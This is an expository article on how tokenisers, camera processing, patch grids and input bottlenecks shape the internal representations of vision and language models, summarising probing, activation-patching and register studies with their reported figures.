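# How sensors, tokenisers and action interfaces shape the representations AI models learn

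## Representations, interfaces and frames of reference

An AI model's interface is everything through which it exchanges information with the world. A language model's interface is mainly a tokeniser, a program that cuts text into tokens, which are often pieces of words. The model receives and emits tokens, and never handles letters as such. A vision transformer, a common type of image model, receives camera images after software has resized them and divided them into patches, which are small squares of pixels. Robot controllers also need an output interface, since their designers must decide whether the controller issues joint angles, gripper displacements or some other command.

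As a model processes an input, its units take on numerical values called activations. A representation is a pattern of activations that carries information about the input or the model's situation. If a pattern appears when a language model processes "Paris", "Rome" and "Cairo" but not "Milan", it may represent being a capital city. The interface may shape such patterns a great deal or hardly at all. How much it does so matters to anyone looking inside models for familiar human concepts, because their search may miss information that the model arranges differently, or represents from a different point of view, than they expect.

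### Reading and changing activations

Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass a sequence of tokens through a stack of layers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, write the stream as a sum. In simplified notation, after n layers it is

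hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

Here h₀ is the starting vector that the model looks up for the token, so the tokeniser determines which starting vectors exist. Each a is the contribution of a layer's attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and each m is the contribution of a small network that processes each position separately. The token "bank" starts from the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, and the layers then add information from the context.

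A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen variable from a model's activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations, w·h + b. To build one for sentiment, a researcher might record the residual stream over a few thousand film reviews and fit the weights w so that the sum is high for praise and low for complaint. A non-linear probe adds one or more hidden layers, so it can read more complicated arrangements, including some that a linear probe misses. For example, a model might represent a compass bearing θ as the two numbers cos θ and sin θ, which places all bearings on a circle. No weighted sum of these numbers returns θ around the whole circle, because every such sum is a wave of the form r cos(θ − φ), but a non-linear probe can recover the angle. The circle is a simple case of a manifold, a curve or surface in activation space along which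 a quantity varies smoothly.

High probe accuracy shows that a variable is decodable, but Barez and colleagues warn against concluding that the model uses it. Later layers may not use the information, or the probe may have picked up a correlate, such as word frequency instead of part of speech. A sufficiently flexible probe can even fit noise. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. If the difference is small, the probe's accuracy is weak evidence about the representation.

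Researchers test whether a model uses what its activations encode by changing those activations and observing how the model's behaviour changes. One method erases a direction. If w is the direction that the sentiment probe found, replacing the activation vector h with h − (h·w / |w|²)w removes the component along w, and the researcher then checks whether the model still continues a review in the right tone. A change in behaviour suggests that the model relied on the erased information, though the erasure may have damaged something else as well. If behaviour stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, since the model may encode the same information elsewhere. Activation patching instead replaces the component along w in a hostile review's activations with the component from a favourable review. If the output turns friendlier, the model uses the information along that direction.

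Probes require the researcher to choose a variable in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few active features from a large learned dictionary, and in its standard form its training minimises

|h − Dz|² + λ|z|₁

where D holds the dictionary, z holds the strength of each feature, and |z|₁ is the sum of those strengths. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of features, with λ setting the balance. On a sentence about trams in Lisbon, a sparse autoencoder might activate one feature for Portuguese places and another for rail transport; researchers attach these names afterwards, by looking at the inputs on which each feature is most active. The method presupposes that activations are roughly sums of fixed directions. Barez and colleagues regard that as a useful approximation for some representations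 and list a good deal of evidence against it for others.

### Content, format and frame of reference

An interface can affect the content of a representation, meaning which information gets in at all. A greyscale camera removes colour, and no later processing brings it back. Information theory states the limit exactly. Let W be a fact about the world, X the model's input, and H the activations that the trained model computes from X. Then

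I(W; H) ≤ I(W; X)

where I measures how far knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Processing can lose information about W and cannot create any. To this extent the dependence is trivial, and nobody needs an experiment to establish it. It is only partly trivial because inputs often carry facts indirectly. A grey photograph of a banana still shows the banana's shape, and a model whose training captions mentioned yellow bananas can infer the colour. The inequality sets a ceiling and leaves open how much of the available information a model will pick up.

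Format is how information is arranged within the activations, such as one direction per variable or a circle. Two interfaces can deliver identical content and still favour different formats. For example, one tokeniser may split 1234 into four single digits and another into 12 and 34. Both splits are reversible, so both models have the same ceiling on content, and a large enough network could convert either input into any arrangement. Whether training erases the difference in format depends on how hard the conversion is for the network and how much it improves predictions. The inequality determines neither, so the influence of an interface on format is an empirical question.

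The same holds for the frame of reference, the standpoint or coordinate system that gives a variable its value. A cup may be 40 centimetres in front of a robot and also at the north edge of a table. An egocentric encoding locates the cup relative to the viewer's body, and an allocentric one locates it relative to the surroundings. Given its own position and heading, a system can convert between the two, so content again does not determine which one the system will use, but the form of its actions might. A controller that outputs displacements of its gripper needs the cup's distance from the gripper at every step, whereas one that outputs target positions in the room could use room coordinates throughout.

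Some of the brain's frames of reference are tied to action. *Sensorimotor Contingencies* (Pak, 2023), an overview of research on the link between movement and perception, describes neurons whose visual responses shift with the position of a limb. Such a neuron might respond to vertical edges 40 degrees to the right when the arm is centred, and 60 degrees to the right when the arm reaches to the right. Researchers found cells in macaques that respond to positions relative to a tool, apparently only while the animal is using it.

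Perspectival encoding means encoding a variable relative to the observer, the actor or the current step. In a board game with black and white pieces, let s be +1 for a black piece and −1 for a white one, and let p be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The product m = s·p is then +1 if the piece belongs to the player to move ("mine") and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. It flips every turn, even when the piece stays where it is. Anyone who knows p can convert s to m and back, but a linear probe cannot, because no weighted sum of two such variables separates the cases where their product is +1 from those where it is −1. A researcher who uses a linear probe to look for "black" in a model that encodes "mine" and the player to move may wrongly conclude that the model does not keep track of the board.

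Relational encoding captures relations between items, such as distance, order or similarity, instead of properties of each item alone. For example, "closer to A than to B" compares the distances |x − a| and |x − b|, and shifting or rotating the coordinate system changes neither. Changing the observer or the player to move, while keeping the scene fixed, distinguishes relational from perspectival encoding. This turns "mine" into "yours" but doesn't affect whether x is closer to A than to B. Some variables are both relational and perspectival, such as "the town nearest to me", where the observer is one of the items in the relation.

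### Umwelt, movement and a single shared world

The idea that an organism's senses and capacity for action determine the world it lives in long predates modern neural networks. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word Umwelt for the part of the world that an organism can sense and act on. His best-known example is the tick. Uexküll (1934), in *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, describes a blind and deaf female that waits on a twig until she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off, and then drops. If she lands on something warm, she searches for a hairless spot and burrows in; if it is cold, she climbs back up. She has no sense of taste, and experimenters found that she will drink any fluid of the right temperature through an artificial membrane. Nothing else about the mammal enters her Umwelt, which *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*,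 a later translation of the same book, defines as "only a piece cut out of its surroundings". Uexküll also thought that Umwelten differ in resolution. Each visual element of an eye yields a single place with no detail inside it, so a fly's coarser eye produces a coarser world. He would have resisted applying the concept to computers, since he held that an Umwelt belongs to a perceiving subject and devoted much of the book to attacking the view of animals as machines.

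The sensorimotor view of perception gives movement a larger role. O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, define sensorimotor contingencies as the rules that govern how sensory input changes when the perceiver acts. The image on the retina shifts and distorts when the eyes rotate, and expands when the body moves forward. Sound does not change in these ways, but turning the head changes the delay between its arrival at the two ears. O'Regan and Noë argue that seeing differs from hearing because of these rules, not because of the nerve pathways involved. They compare the brain to engineers whose underwater vessel has had its cables scrambled, and who work out what each lever and dial does by watching how the readings change as they press the controls. Some regularities hold whatever code the optic nerve uses. For example, if an eye moves along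 a very long straight line, the line keeps stimulating the same photoreceptors, so the resulting pattern in the brain stays constant. O'Regan and Noë also deny that activity in an internal representation produces the experience of seeing, but their point about contingencies does not depend on that claim, and roboticists have adopted the point without it. Laflaquière (2018), in *Grounding the Experience of a Visual Field through Sensorimotor Contingencies*, simulated an agent with a sensor loosely modelled on the human retina and no prior knowledge of that sensor, and proposed a way for the agent to capture, in a predictive model, the regularities that the sensor imposes on its experience.

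A view opposed to both holds that good models recover one structure of the world whatever their inputs. On this view, photographs and sentences are different traces of the same reality, so models' representations should approach a common form as capacity and data grow, and any remaining differences are errors or signs of incomplete learning. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis states this idea for neural networks. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) connect it with metaphysical realism, the doctrine that the world has a single structure independent of any observer. They expect systems to agree only where the constraints on them overlap. A bee sees ultraviolet and not red, for example, and they doubt that more brain capacity and more data would give it human representations. A defender of convergence can accept this example, since everyone agrees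 that the bee's eyes limit the content it can represent. The disagreement is sharper over format and frame of reference, where the input permits several solutions and something other than the available information has to select one.

### Evidence that an interface made the difference

Bosch and colleagues count architecture, training data and learning objective among the constraints that determine a network's Umwelt. Two models with different Umwelten will therefore often differ in several respects at once, so any of these could explain a difference between their representations. The strongest test of an interface changes it while holding data, architecture and objective fixed. For a tokeniser, this means training two copies of one network on the same text, one with numbers split into single digits and the other with digits in groups, then applying the same probes and interventions to both.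 Each version needs several training runs, because networks that start from different random weights also end up somewhat different.

Even this design rarely changes only one thing. A tokeniser that cuts text more finely produces longer sequences, so the network does more computation per sentence. It also changes the task of predicting the next token, because the tokens themselves are different. Careful experimenters control for these side effects where they can and report the rest.

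Held and Hein's experiment with kittens, which Pak recounts, applied similar reasoning to animals. Both active and passive kittens moved, but only the active ones controlled their movement and had visual input coupled to it. On a visual cliff, an apparatus with an apparent drop, only the active kittens recognised the edge. The result points to control over movement, rather than movement alone, as the cause.

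Finding a variable in one trained model is weaker evidence that the interface shaped what the model learnt. If a linear probe can decode "mine" from a game-playing network, the network encodes that variable, and a successful intervention would show that the network also uses it. Neither result shows that the interface was responsible, because the network might have learnt the same variable with a different interface. Comparing two published models with different tokenisers helps a little, but such models usually differ in training data and size too. Researchers can also alter a trained model's input, for example by splitting words in unusual places, but this measures how much the model depends on its usual input, not what it would have learnt if trained on different input from the start.

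## Image encoders: camera traces, input bottlenecks and patches

An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into an embedding, a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers that other software can search, compare or classify. Before a photograph reaches an encoder, a lens and sensor capture it, the camera's software compresses it, and other programs often resize or sharpen it. These steps change the pixels in ways people rarely notice. The difference between two compression settings has no obvious use in recognising dogs, so one might expect training to discard it.

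### Camera traces in embeddings

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) checked this on 47 published encoders in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. Twenty-four are contrastive vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn to give a photograph and its caption similar embeddings. Eleven are supervised models, which learnt to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard dataset. The other twelve, including DINO and DINOv2, are self-supervised models, which learn without labels or captions, largely by producing similar outputs for differently altered copies of the same picture.

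Ramos and colleagues tested whether an image encoder's embeddings reveal how a picture was processed after it was taken. They used pictures from ImageNet and from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, and gave each training picture a random setting of JPEG compression, sharpening, resizing or interpolation (the formula that computes new pixels during resizing). They then froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier to recover the setting from the embedding. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time for JPEG compression, which had six settings, and 33.3% for sharpening and resizing, which had three each. On ImageNet, the best vision-language models exceeded 80% for all three. Interpolation was harder to recover, but the best models still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. Self-supervised models generally had the lowest scores.

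Nobody can change the make of a camera after the picture exists, so for this part the researchers needed photographs whose files record how they were taken. They collected 356,459 from the photo-sharing site Flickr, spread over the months from January 2000 to August 2024, with at most ten per user per month, and called the collection FlickrExif. A classifier could cheat on such data. If bird photographers favour long lenses, for instance, a bird in the picture gives away the focal length. To limit this, Ramos and colleagues put different photographers in the training and test sets and covered the central 95% of every picture, which leaves only a thin border and makes the objects unrecognisable to the encoders. (The current version of the paper applies the mask after cropping, and its 95% is equivalent to the 90% in the version presented at the ICCV conference.)

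Even from the border, the classifiers often beat chance at identifying the manufacturer, which is 11.1% with nine makes. Accuracy exceeded 20% for every vision-language model and 30% for some. No self-supervised model reached 30%, and some supervised models stayed below 20%. The gaps between training methods were narrower than for compression and sharpening, and self-supervised models did best on a few of the camera attributes. Accuracy rose when the researchers masked less of the picture. They interpret this as evidence that subject matter and camera settings are correlated, although a larger visible area also gives the encoder more pixels containing camera traces.

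The size of the traces relative to the rest of the embedding also matters, and a classifier's accuracy does not measure it. For each photograph in FlickrExif, Ramos and colleagues looked at the ten others with the most similar embeddings and counted how many came from the same type of camera, smartphone or not. With equal numbers of each type, an encoder unaffected by camera type would score about 50%. One CLIP model scored 70.0%, against 54.1% for a DINOv2 model and 53.1% for a supervised vision transformer. The pictures were unmasked in this test, so part of the excess may come from people photographing different things with their phones. But all the encoders received the same pictures, and subject matter alone would not obviously put CLIP so far ahead.

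To test whether the traces disturb object recognition, the researchers classified each test picture by its nearest neighbours among labelled pictures, using ten neighbours on ImageNet and one on iNaturalist. They did this in five set-ups, which differ in which labelled pictures had the same processing as the test picture.

| Set-up | Labelled pictures of the same class | Labelled pictures of other classes | Accuracy |
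|---|---|---|---|
| All-same | same processing | same processing | baseline |
| All-diff | different | different | usually slightly below baseline |
| Pos-same | same | different | higher, strongly so for some models |
| Neg-same | different | same | lower, strongly so for some models |
| Uniform | random | random | usually slightly below baseline |

A simple formula reproduces most of this pattern. Suppose the similarity between two embeddings is a·c + b·p, where c is 1 if the pictures show the same class, p is 1 if they have had the same processing, and each is otherwise 0. In the all-same set-up, pictures of the right class score a + b and the others score b. In all-diff, the scores are a and 0. The right class leads by a in both cases, so accuracy hardly changes. In pos-same the lead grows to a + b, and in neg-same it shrinks to a − b, which is negative if processing affects similarity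 more than content does. Most earlier robustness studies resemble all-diff, with clean training pictures and altered test pictures, so they would miss the effect. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation made almost no difference. Vision-language models were the most sensitive and self-supervised models the least.

Pos-same and neg-same are artificial because they require a new training set for every test picture. In a second experiment, closer to ordinary use, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, from the same angle and without flash. They call these pairs PairCams. Given one photograph of a pair, an encoder had to find its partner in a database. Every encoder did worse when the other pictures in the database came from the same type of camera as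 the query, and one that had been almost perfect fell below 85%. Both pictures in a pair show the same thing, so differences in subject matter between the cameras cannot explain the drop.

Ramos and colleagues suspect that the cause is a lack of augmentation, which means randomly altering pictures during training. Self-supervised methods distort colours and blur heavily, and they train the model to give similar outputs for the original and the distorted copy, which encourages it to ignore such differences. CLIP's training includes little augmentation of this kind. The researchers tested their idea by training a CLIP-style model on one dataset with and without DINOv2's colour augmentations, both from scratch and starting from an existing model. Augmentation greatly reduced the traces of processing and their influence on recognition. It reduced camera traces less, and less consistently, perhaps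 because random colour shifts resemble the effects of compression or sharpening more than those of a particular lens.

This comparison is close to ideal, and it shows that augmentation is part of the explanation. It can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP, another vision-language model, also lacks heavy augmentation yet encodes less about JPEG compression than its relatives. The result does show that training, as well as the camera, determines how much of these marks remains in the embedding. Developers often freeze these encoders and build other systems on top of them, including robot controllers, so any remaining marks are passed on to those systems.

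### Exposure settings and the benchmarks that test them

The variations in Ramos and colleagues' study are deliberately mild. A bad exposure is more drastic because it removes information before any encoder can process it. ImageNet-ES, a 2024 benchmark, uses photographs of ImageNet pictures displayed on a screen to measure the damage, taken under controlled lighting with many camera settings. Its successor, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, uses pictures printed on plastic banners.

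*Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that a CLIP model recognises the object in 87.6% of the original pictures, but that with the camera on automatic exposure its accuracy falls to 48.98% on ImageNet-ES and 37.65% on ImageNet-ES-Diverse. Im and colleagues first tried adding digital changes of hue, saturation and brightness to seven methods that adapt CLIP to the pictures it receives, which lowered the accuracy of all seven on ImageNet-ES. They then changed the camera settings and left the model as it was. Their method takes up to 27 exposures of a scene with different combinations of sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture, keeps those whose internal statistics in CLIP are closest to those of ordinary ImageNet pictures, and takes a vote among the predictions from these exposures. This raised accuracy to 87.85% on ImageNet-ES and 67.28% on ImageNet-ES-Diverse. The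 difference between the two remedies is expected from the information-theoretic limit, since digital changes cannot restore detail that the sensor never recorded.

It is less certain how much of the drop is due to exposure. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the procedure behind ImageNet-ES-Diverse for 20 of its pictures. They made four versions of the benchmark, varying only print size and camera zoom, and averaged the accuracy of 12 classifier configurations. With automatic exposure, average accuracy was 28.43% on the released photographs of those 20 pictures and between 53.89% and 87.61% on the rebuilt versions, with the highest figures for the larger prints. Results on a benchmark meant to measure the effects of light and camera settings therefore also depend heavily on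 how the pictures were printed and framed.

The ranking of methods changed too. Lens, which picks the exposure on which the classifier is most confident, beat automatic exposure by 49.03% to 28.43% on the released photographs. It was slightly behind in all four rebuilt versions, and clearly behind (51.39% to 62.50%) when Yuan and colleagues photographed real objects. They plausibly suggest that the original gap may have arisen because the camera set its exposure for the large white page around a small print, which left the picture too dark. They could not check this without the uncropped originals.

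Twenty prints and four toy-sized objects are a small sample, and Yuan and colleagues did not test the method of Im and colleagues or the older screen-based benchmark. Their results also suggest that better exposure could improve accuracy further. Choosing the best setting for each picture and classifier in hindsight would have brought accuracy to 79% to 96% in the rebuilt versions, though this range is somewhat inflated because the best of 27 attempts will include some lucky guesses. Exposure affects how well these encoders perform, but the size of the effect on ImageNet-ES-Diverse may not apply to sensors in general.

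### A network with an optic nerve

The exposure studies all use encoders that were already trained. An older experiment retrained the network for each version of the channel that supplied its images. In *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) wanted to explain a difference between two stages of animal vision. Retinal output cells typically have a centre-surround receptive field, meaning that light in a small spot excites the cell and light in the ring around it inhibits it, or the reverse. In the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process the signal, most cells respond to edges at a particular angle. The optic nerve, which lies between the two stages, has a limited number of fibres.

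Lindsey and colleagues built convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image and produce one output channel per filter. Two layers modelled the retina, and up to four more, followed by a simple classifier, modelled the brain's visual system. The second layer, the retina's output, had 32, 4, 2 or 1 channels, and every other layer had 32. The researchers trained all the layers of each network together to classify greyscale versions of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as trucks and frogs. They repeated the training ten times from different random weights. To find a unit's preferred pattern, they computed how slightly brightening each pixel of a blank image would change the unit's activation.

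When the second layer had 32 channels, its filters were mostly oriented, as in the cortex. With four or fewer, they were centre-surround, and oriented filters appeared in the third layer. Narrowing two successive layers, to imitate the relay station between retina and cortex, produced centre-surround filters in both and oriented filters one layer later. In each case, oriented filters appeared where the network widened again. Many of them combined centre-surround units in a row along the edge the filter detected, which is how the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel had proposed that the cortex builds its edge detectors.

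Reducing the number of channels limits both the number of units and the number of different filters. To separate these effects, Lindsey and colleagues used a layer in which every unit could learn its own filter. Centre-surround patterns still emerged, so the limit on units was responsible. The units also fell into two groups, one excited and one inhibited by light in the centre, as real retinal cells do.

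With a single channel, the narrow layer could have passed on an unaltered copy of the greyscale image, because both hold one number per pixel. The network instead learnt a different arrangement that helped later layers. The first "cortical" layer after the narrow one separated the object classes almost as well as the second layer of a network without a "retina". The experiment is therefore good evidence about how a bottleneck affects the format of a representation.

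The depth of the "cortex" after the narrow layer also affected what the "retina" learned. With a deep "cortex", the "retina" behaved almost linearly and kept more of the image, whereas with a shallow one it discarded more and did some of the classification itself. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this could explain why many retinal cells in mice detect specific things, such as a predator overhead, while the most common retinal cells in primates transmit something close to the raw image. They note that both kinds of cell occur in both kinds of animal, and nobody has shown that evolution produced the difference in the same way as their training procedure.

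Harris, Mihai and Hare (2019), in *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks*, repeated the experiment with colour pictures. As the second layer narrowed, nearly all of its units became colour-opponent, meaning that some hues excited them and others inhibited them, most often along a red-green axis like the one in animal vision. When the researchers randomly shuffled the colour channels of the input, colour opponency vanished but opponency between light and dark areas remained. The narrow layer therefore changed which regularities the network used, but those regularities had to be present in the pictures.

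In more recent work, according to Neuroscience News' *Blurry Beginnings Shape Brain’s Visual Pathways*, MIT researchers trained models on low-quality images and then on high-quality ones, and found units resembling two pathways of the primate visual system, the magnocellular and the parvocellular. That experiment changes the order of the training data and leaves the width of the channel unchanged, so it is related to the bottleneck study but does not replicate it. The bottleneck study is now of historical interest. Its networks had a handful of layers and worked on thumbnail images, and the experimenters put the narrow layer inside the network, after a first layer of full width.

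### Patches and registers

A vision transformer with patches 14 pixels wide splits an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 16 × 16 = 256 patches and turns each one into a token, which starts out with that patch's content and position. Most such models add a class token, whose final activations serve as a summary of the whole image.

In large models this is not always so. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) investigated why DINOv2 did badly with a method that locates objects from a model's internal activations, although its predecessor DINO had done well. About 2% of DINOv2's patch tokens had activation vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These outliers lay mostly on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background. In a 40-layer model, they became distinct around layer 15, and they appeared only after a third of the training.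 Only the three largest of six model sizes had them.

Linear probes showed that outlier tokens hold less information about their own patch than ordinary patch tokens do, but more about the whole image. Probes predicted a patch's position in the grid correctly 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token but only 22.8% from an outlier, and reconstructions of the patch's pixels were also less accurate from outliers. On a dataset of aircraft types, a classifier given a single ordinary token reached 17.1% accuracy, while one given a single outlier reached 79.1%, not far below the class token's 87.3%. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet, where outliers reached 69.0% and ordinary tokens 65.8%. Darcet and colleagues conclude that large models learn to recognise patches with little information of their own and reuse those tokens as working memory for facts about the whole image.

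If so, a model with spare tokens should not produce outliers among its patches. Darcet and colleagues added a few tokens that carry no image content and whose final values are discarded, and called them registers, after the small memory slots of a processor. They trained DINOv2, a supervised model and a CLIP-style model with and without registers. With registers, the outliers disappeared from the patches of all three. In DINOv2, the long vectors appeared in the registers instead, and a register was nearly as informative about aircraft type as an outlier had been (71.1% against 73.3%). Ordinary patch tokens encoded about as much local detail as before. Success at locating objects in one standard test rose from 35.3% to 55.4% for DINOv2 and from 11.7% to 27.1% for the supervised model, but fell slightly for the CLIP-style model. Four registers add less than 2% to the computation, and *ViT-5*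 (2026), an updated design for vision transformers, includes four by default.

This experiment counts as a controlled change of the input format because only the registers were new. With the registers added, the model stored the same information in different tokens.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) later showed how to move the outliers without retraining the model. Jiang and colleagues traced the outliers in a CLIP-style model to its sixth layer, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active on the affected patches. They copied each neuron's highest activation to patches they chose and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The outliers moved to the chosen patches, which in one demonstration formed the shape of a heart. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect. When they added an empty token and moved the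 activations there, the outliers disappeared from the image patches. This raised DINOv2's score for locating objects from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a version trained with registers.

When the researchers switched the neurons off instead of moving their activity, the CLIP-style model's accuracy on ImageNet dropped by about 20%, so the model depends on having the outliers somewhere in the image. They also moved outliers onto the text in photographs of objects with misleading words on them. This reduced the rate at which CLIP named the word instead of the object from 50.5% to 7.5%, about as much as painting over the text did. An outlier therefore erases the local content of the patch it occupies. Probing a background patch may reveal a summary of the whole photograph rather than what the model encodes about that spot.

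The patch grid doesn't fully explain the outliers, but it does influence where they appear. It makes the model use tokens even for empty sky, and outliers tend to occur in redundant patches. They are also more common near the edges of the image, where photographers often leave background. Darcet and colleagues found vertical stripes in a map of outlier positions. They noticed that DINOv2's training code shrank the grid of position signals from 16 × 16 to 7 × 7 without smoothing, which creates a similar striped pattern. The stripes disappeared once they added smoothing, so this preprocessing detail had influenced which tokens the model reused.

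The location of the outliers does not show that patches cause them. DINO and the smaller DINOv2 models also receive patches, and they have no outliers. Model size, length of training and training method all seem to play a part, but Darcet and colleagues could not fully determine which aspects of training are responsible. Language models receive no patches but behave similarly. Jiang and colleagues cite two studies of this behaviour. Xiao and colleagues found that language models direct excessive attention to a few tokens with long vectors, and named these tokens attention sinks. Sun and colleagues traced the sinks to extremely large activations earlier in the network.

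Attention itself may be part of the explanation. An attention head's weights across the tokens must add up to one, so even when no token is useful, the weight has to go somewhere, and a token with little content of its own is a harmless place for it. Jiang and colleagues found that a fixed term added to the attention calculation can serve the same function as the outliers, which fits this account and is not specific to images. However, the outliers in image models also hold a summary of the picture, and the existence of attention sinks in language models does not show that the sinks hold a summary of the text.

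On present evidence, the need for such tokens comes from the transformer and its training, and the patch grid provides convenient places for them. Comparing DINO with DINOv2 cannot settle this, because they differ in training method and often in size as well as in patch width. A direct test would be to train the same model with several patch sizes, keeping everything else the same, and count the outliers in each version.

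## Language models: words and spelling rebuilt from tokens

A patch grid cuts every image in the same places, but a tokeniser cuts text according to how often sequences of letters occurred in an earlier sample of text. Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which Zheng, Liu and colleagues describe in *Broken Tokens?* (2025). To build the vocabulary, a program treats each byte of a large body of text as a token (one byte per character in plain English), then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token until the vocabulary is large enough. Llama 2 has about 32,000 tokens and Llama 3 about 128,000. To encode new text, the tokeniser splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order. No merge crosses a space. The tokeniser also processes numbers, which affects how models do arithmetic.

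Take the rare word "nightjar", a nocturnal bird, and two invented vocabularies. The first comes from English text and includes, in this order, the merges g+h, gh+t, i+ght, n+ight, a+r and j+ar. The second comes from text with little English in it and includes only n+i, g+h and a+r. The results are

- first vocabulary: night | jar
- second vocabulary: ni | gh | t | j | ar

The model receives an index number for each piece, perhaps 4021 and 877 for the first split. The number 4021 doesn't indicate that the token has five letters or contains an "i", and nothing marks the five pieces of the second split as one word. The first token of a word usually includes the space before it, so a model can learn which numbers begin a word, but the end of a word is clear only once the next one starts.

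Real tokenisers split words in stranger ways. Llama 2's tokeniser splits "northeastern" into n | ort | he | astern, and uses two tokens for "Hawaii" but four for "hawaii". *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4's tokeniser uses 22 different tokens to cover 16 ways of writing "strawberry" with different capitals, spaces and punctuation. All these splits can be reversed using the vocabulary list, but that list is not part of the input, so the model has to learn how its tokens are spelled from indirect evidence in its training text.

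### How early layers join the pieces

Two studies from 2024 looked for where models combine the pieces of a word. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to predict the token at a given position, and its neighbours, from the activations at that position. At the last token of a multi-token word, or of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy fell sharply within the early layers, which did not happen at other positions. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the pieces with a representation of the whole. However, information about the pieces may have survived in a non-linear format. They also used the drop in accuracy to detect such units automatically. For Llama-2-7B, this method found about 1,800 sequences in 500 Wikipedia articles. Of these, 44.9%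 were multi-token words or names, but the method missed more than 98% of the multi-token words in the text.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether a model rebuilds a whole word from its pieces. They took words that have their own token, such as "cats", and split them into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". At each layer of Llama-2-7B, they compared the activations at the last piece with the starting vector of every token in the vocabulary. By layer 15, the closest match was the intact word in more than 80% of cases. When they introduced a typo instead of splitting the word, the model still recovered the correctly spelt word about 40% of the time.

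Words outside the vocabulary have no starting vector to compare with, so the researchers copied the activations at each word's last token into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice, putting them where the word would go. With activations from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full multi-token word in 64% of cases, although it had received one unfamiliar vector instead of the usual tokens. This is good evidence that the model forms units its tokeniser does not have. However, 22.6% of the words failed at every layer, so the model either doesn't form these units for every word or forms some that this method can't detect.

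Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the rebuilt words. They asked Llama-2-7B for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two, and it answered 88% correctly. They then deleted the few contributions matching the country's name from the feedforward networks, which process each position separately within each layer. Accuracy fell to 41%, compared with 74% when they deleted the same number of contributions at random.

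Activation patching has since narrowed down where the merging starts. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used pairs of split words that share one piece. For example, Llama-2-7B rebuilds "poor" well from po | or but "error" badly from err | or. Busigin and Pinter measured success by how closely the late activations at the last piece matched those for the intact word. They then copied activations from the successful run into the failed one to see whether "poor" would emerge there.

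When the pairs shared their last piece, copying the attention output of Layer 1 (the second layer, as numbering starts at zero) closed 53% of the gap between failure and success. When the pairs shared their first piece, as in fo | lder and fo | od, copying the attention output closed only 1%, but copying the feedforward output of the same layer closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier piece, and the feedforward network combines it with the last one. Attention at this layer also carries information between separate words, but copying its output had about an eighth of the effect in that case.

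Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in all twelve models they tested. It took one to five layers in models whose attention uses a rotary encoding of relative positions, and five to ten in models that learn a vector for each absolute position. They suspect that attention heads in the rotary models can pick out the preceding token more easily, but have not tested this.

It is less clear whether the feedforward networks look words up or compute them. Kaplan and colleagues favour retrieval from an internal lexicon, though a "soft" one that combines several vectors per word. Busigin and Pinter argue against discrete retrieval because the quality of the rebuilt word changed smoothly, with no threshold, as they scaled the feedforward output up or down. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because scaling the output would also make a looked-up vector take effect gradually.

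The model rebuilds many arbitrarily split words, but its success depends a good deal on where the cut falls. When "advanced" is split as ad | vanced, Llama-2-7B predicts much the same continuations as it does after the intact word, such as "technology". When the split is advance | d, it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of a new word. In the best-rebuilt fifth of splits, the model's top next-token prediction matched its prediction for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the worst-rebuilt fifth. These figures overstate the problem in ordinary use, where the tokeniser would have kept all of these words whole. Busigin and Pinter's method can't test words that have no token of their own, because there is no intact version to compare them with.

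### Words fed in letter by letter

Single characters are tokens too, so researchers can spell out an entire prompt to a model without changing its vocabulary. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 20 benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept 90.8% of its usual performance, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 79.4% and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 62.0%, although their tokenisers would never split ordinary text this way.

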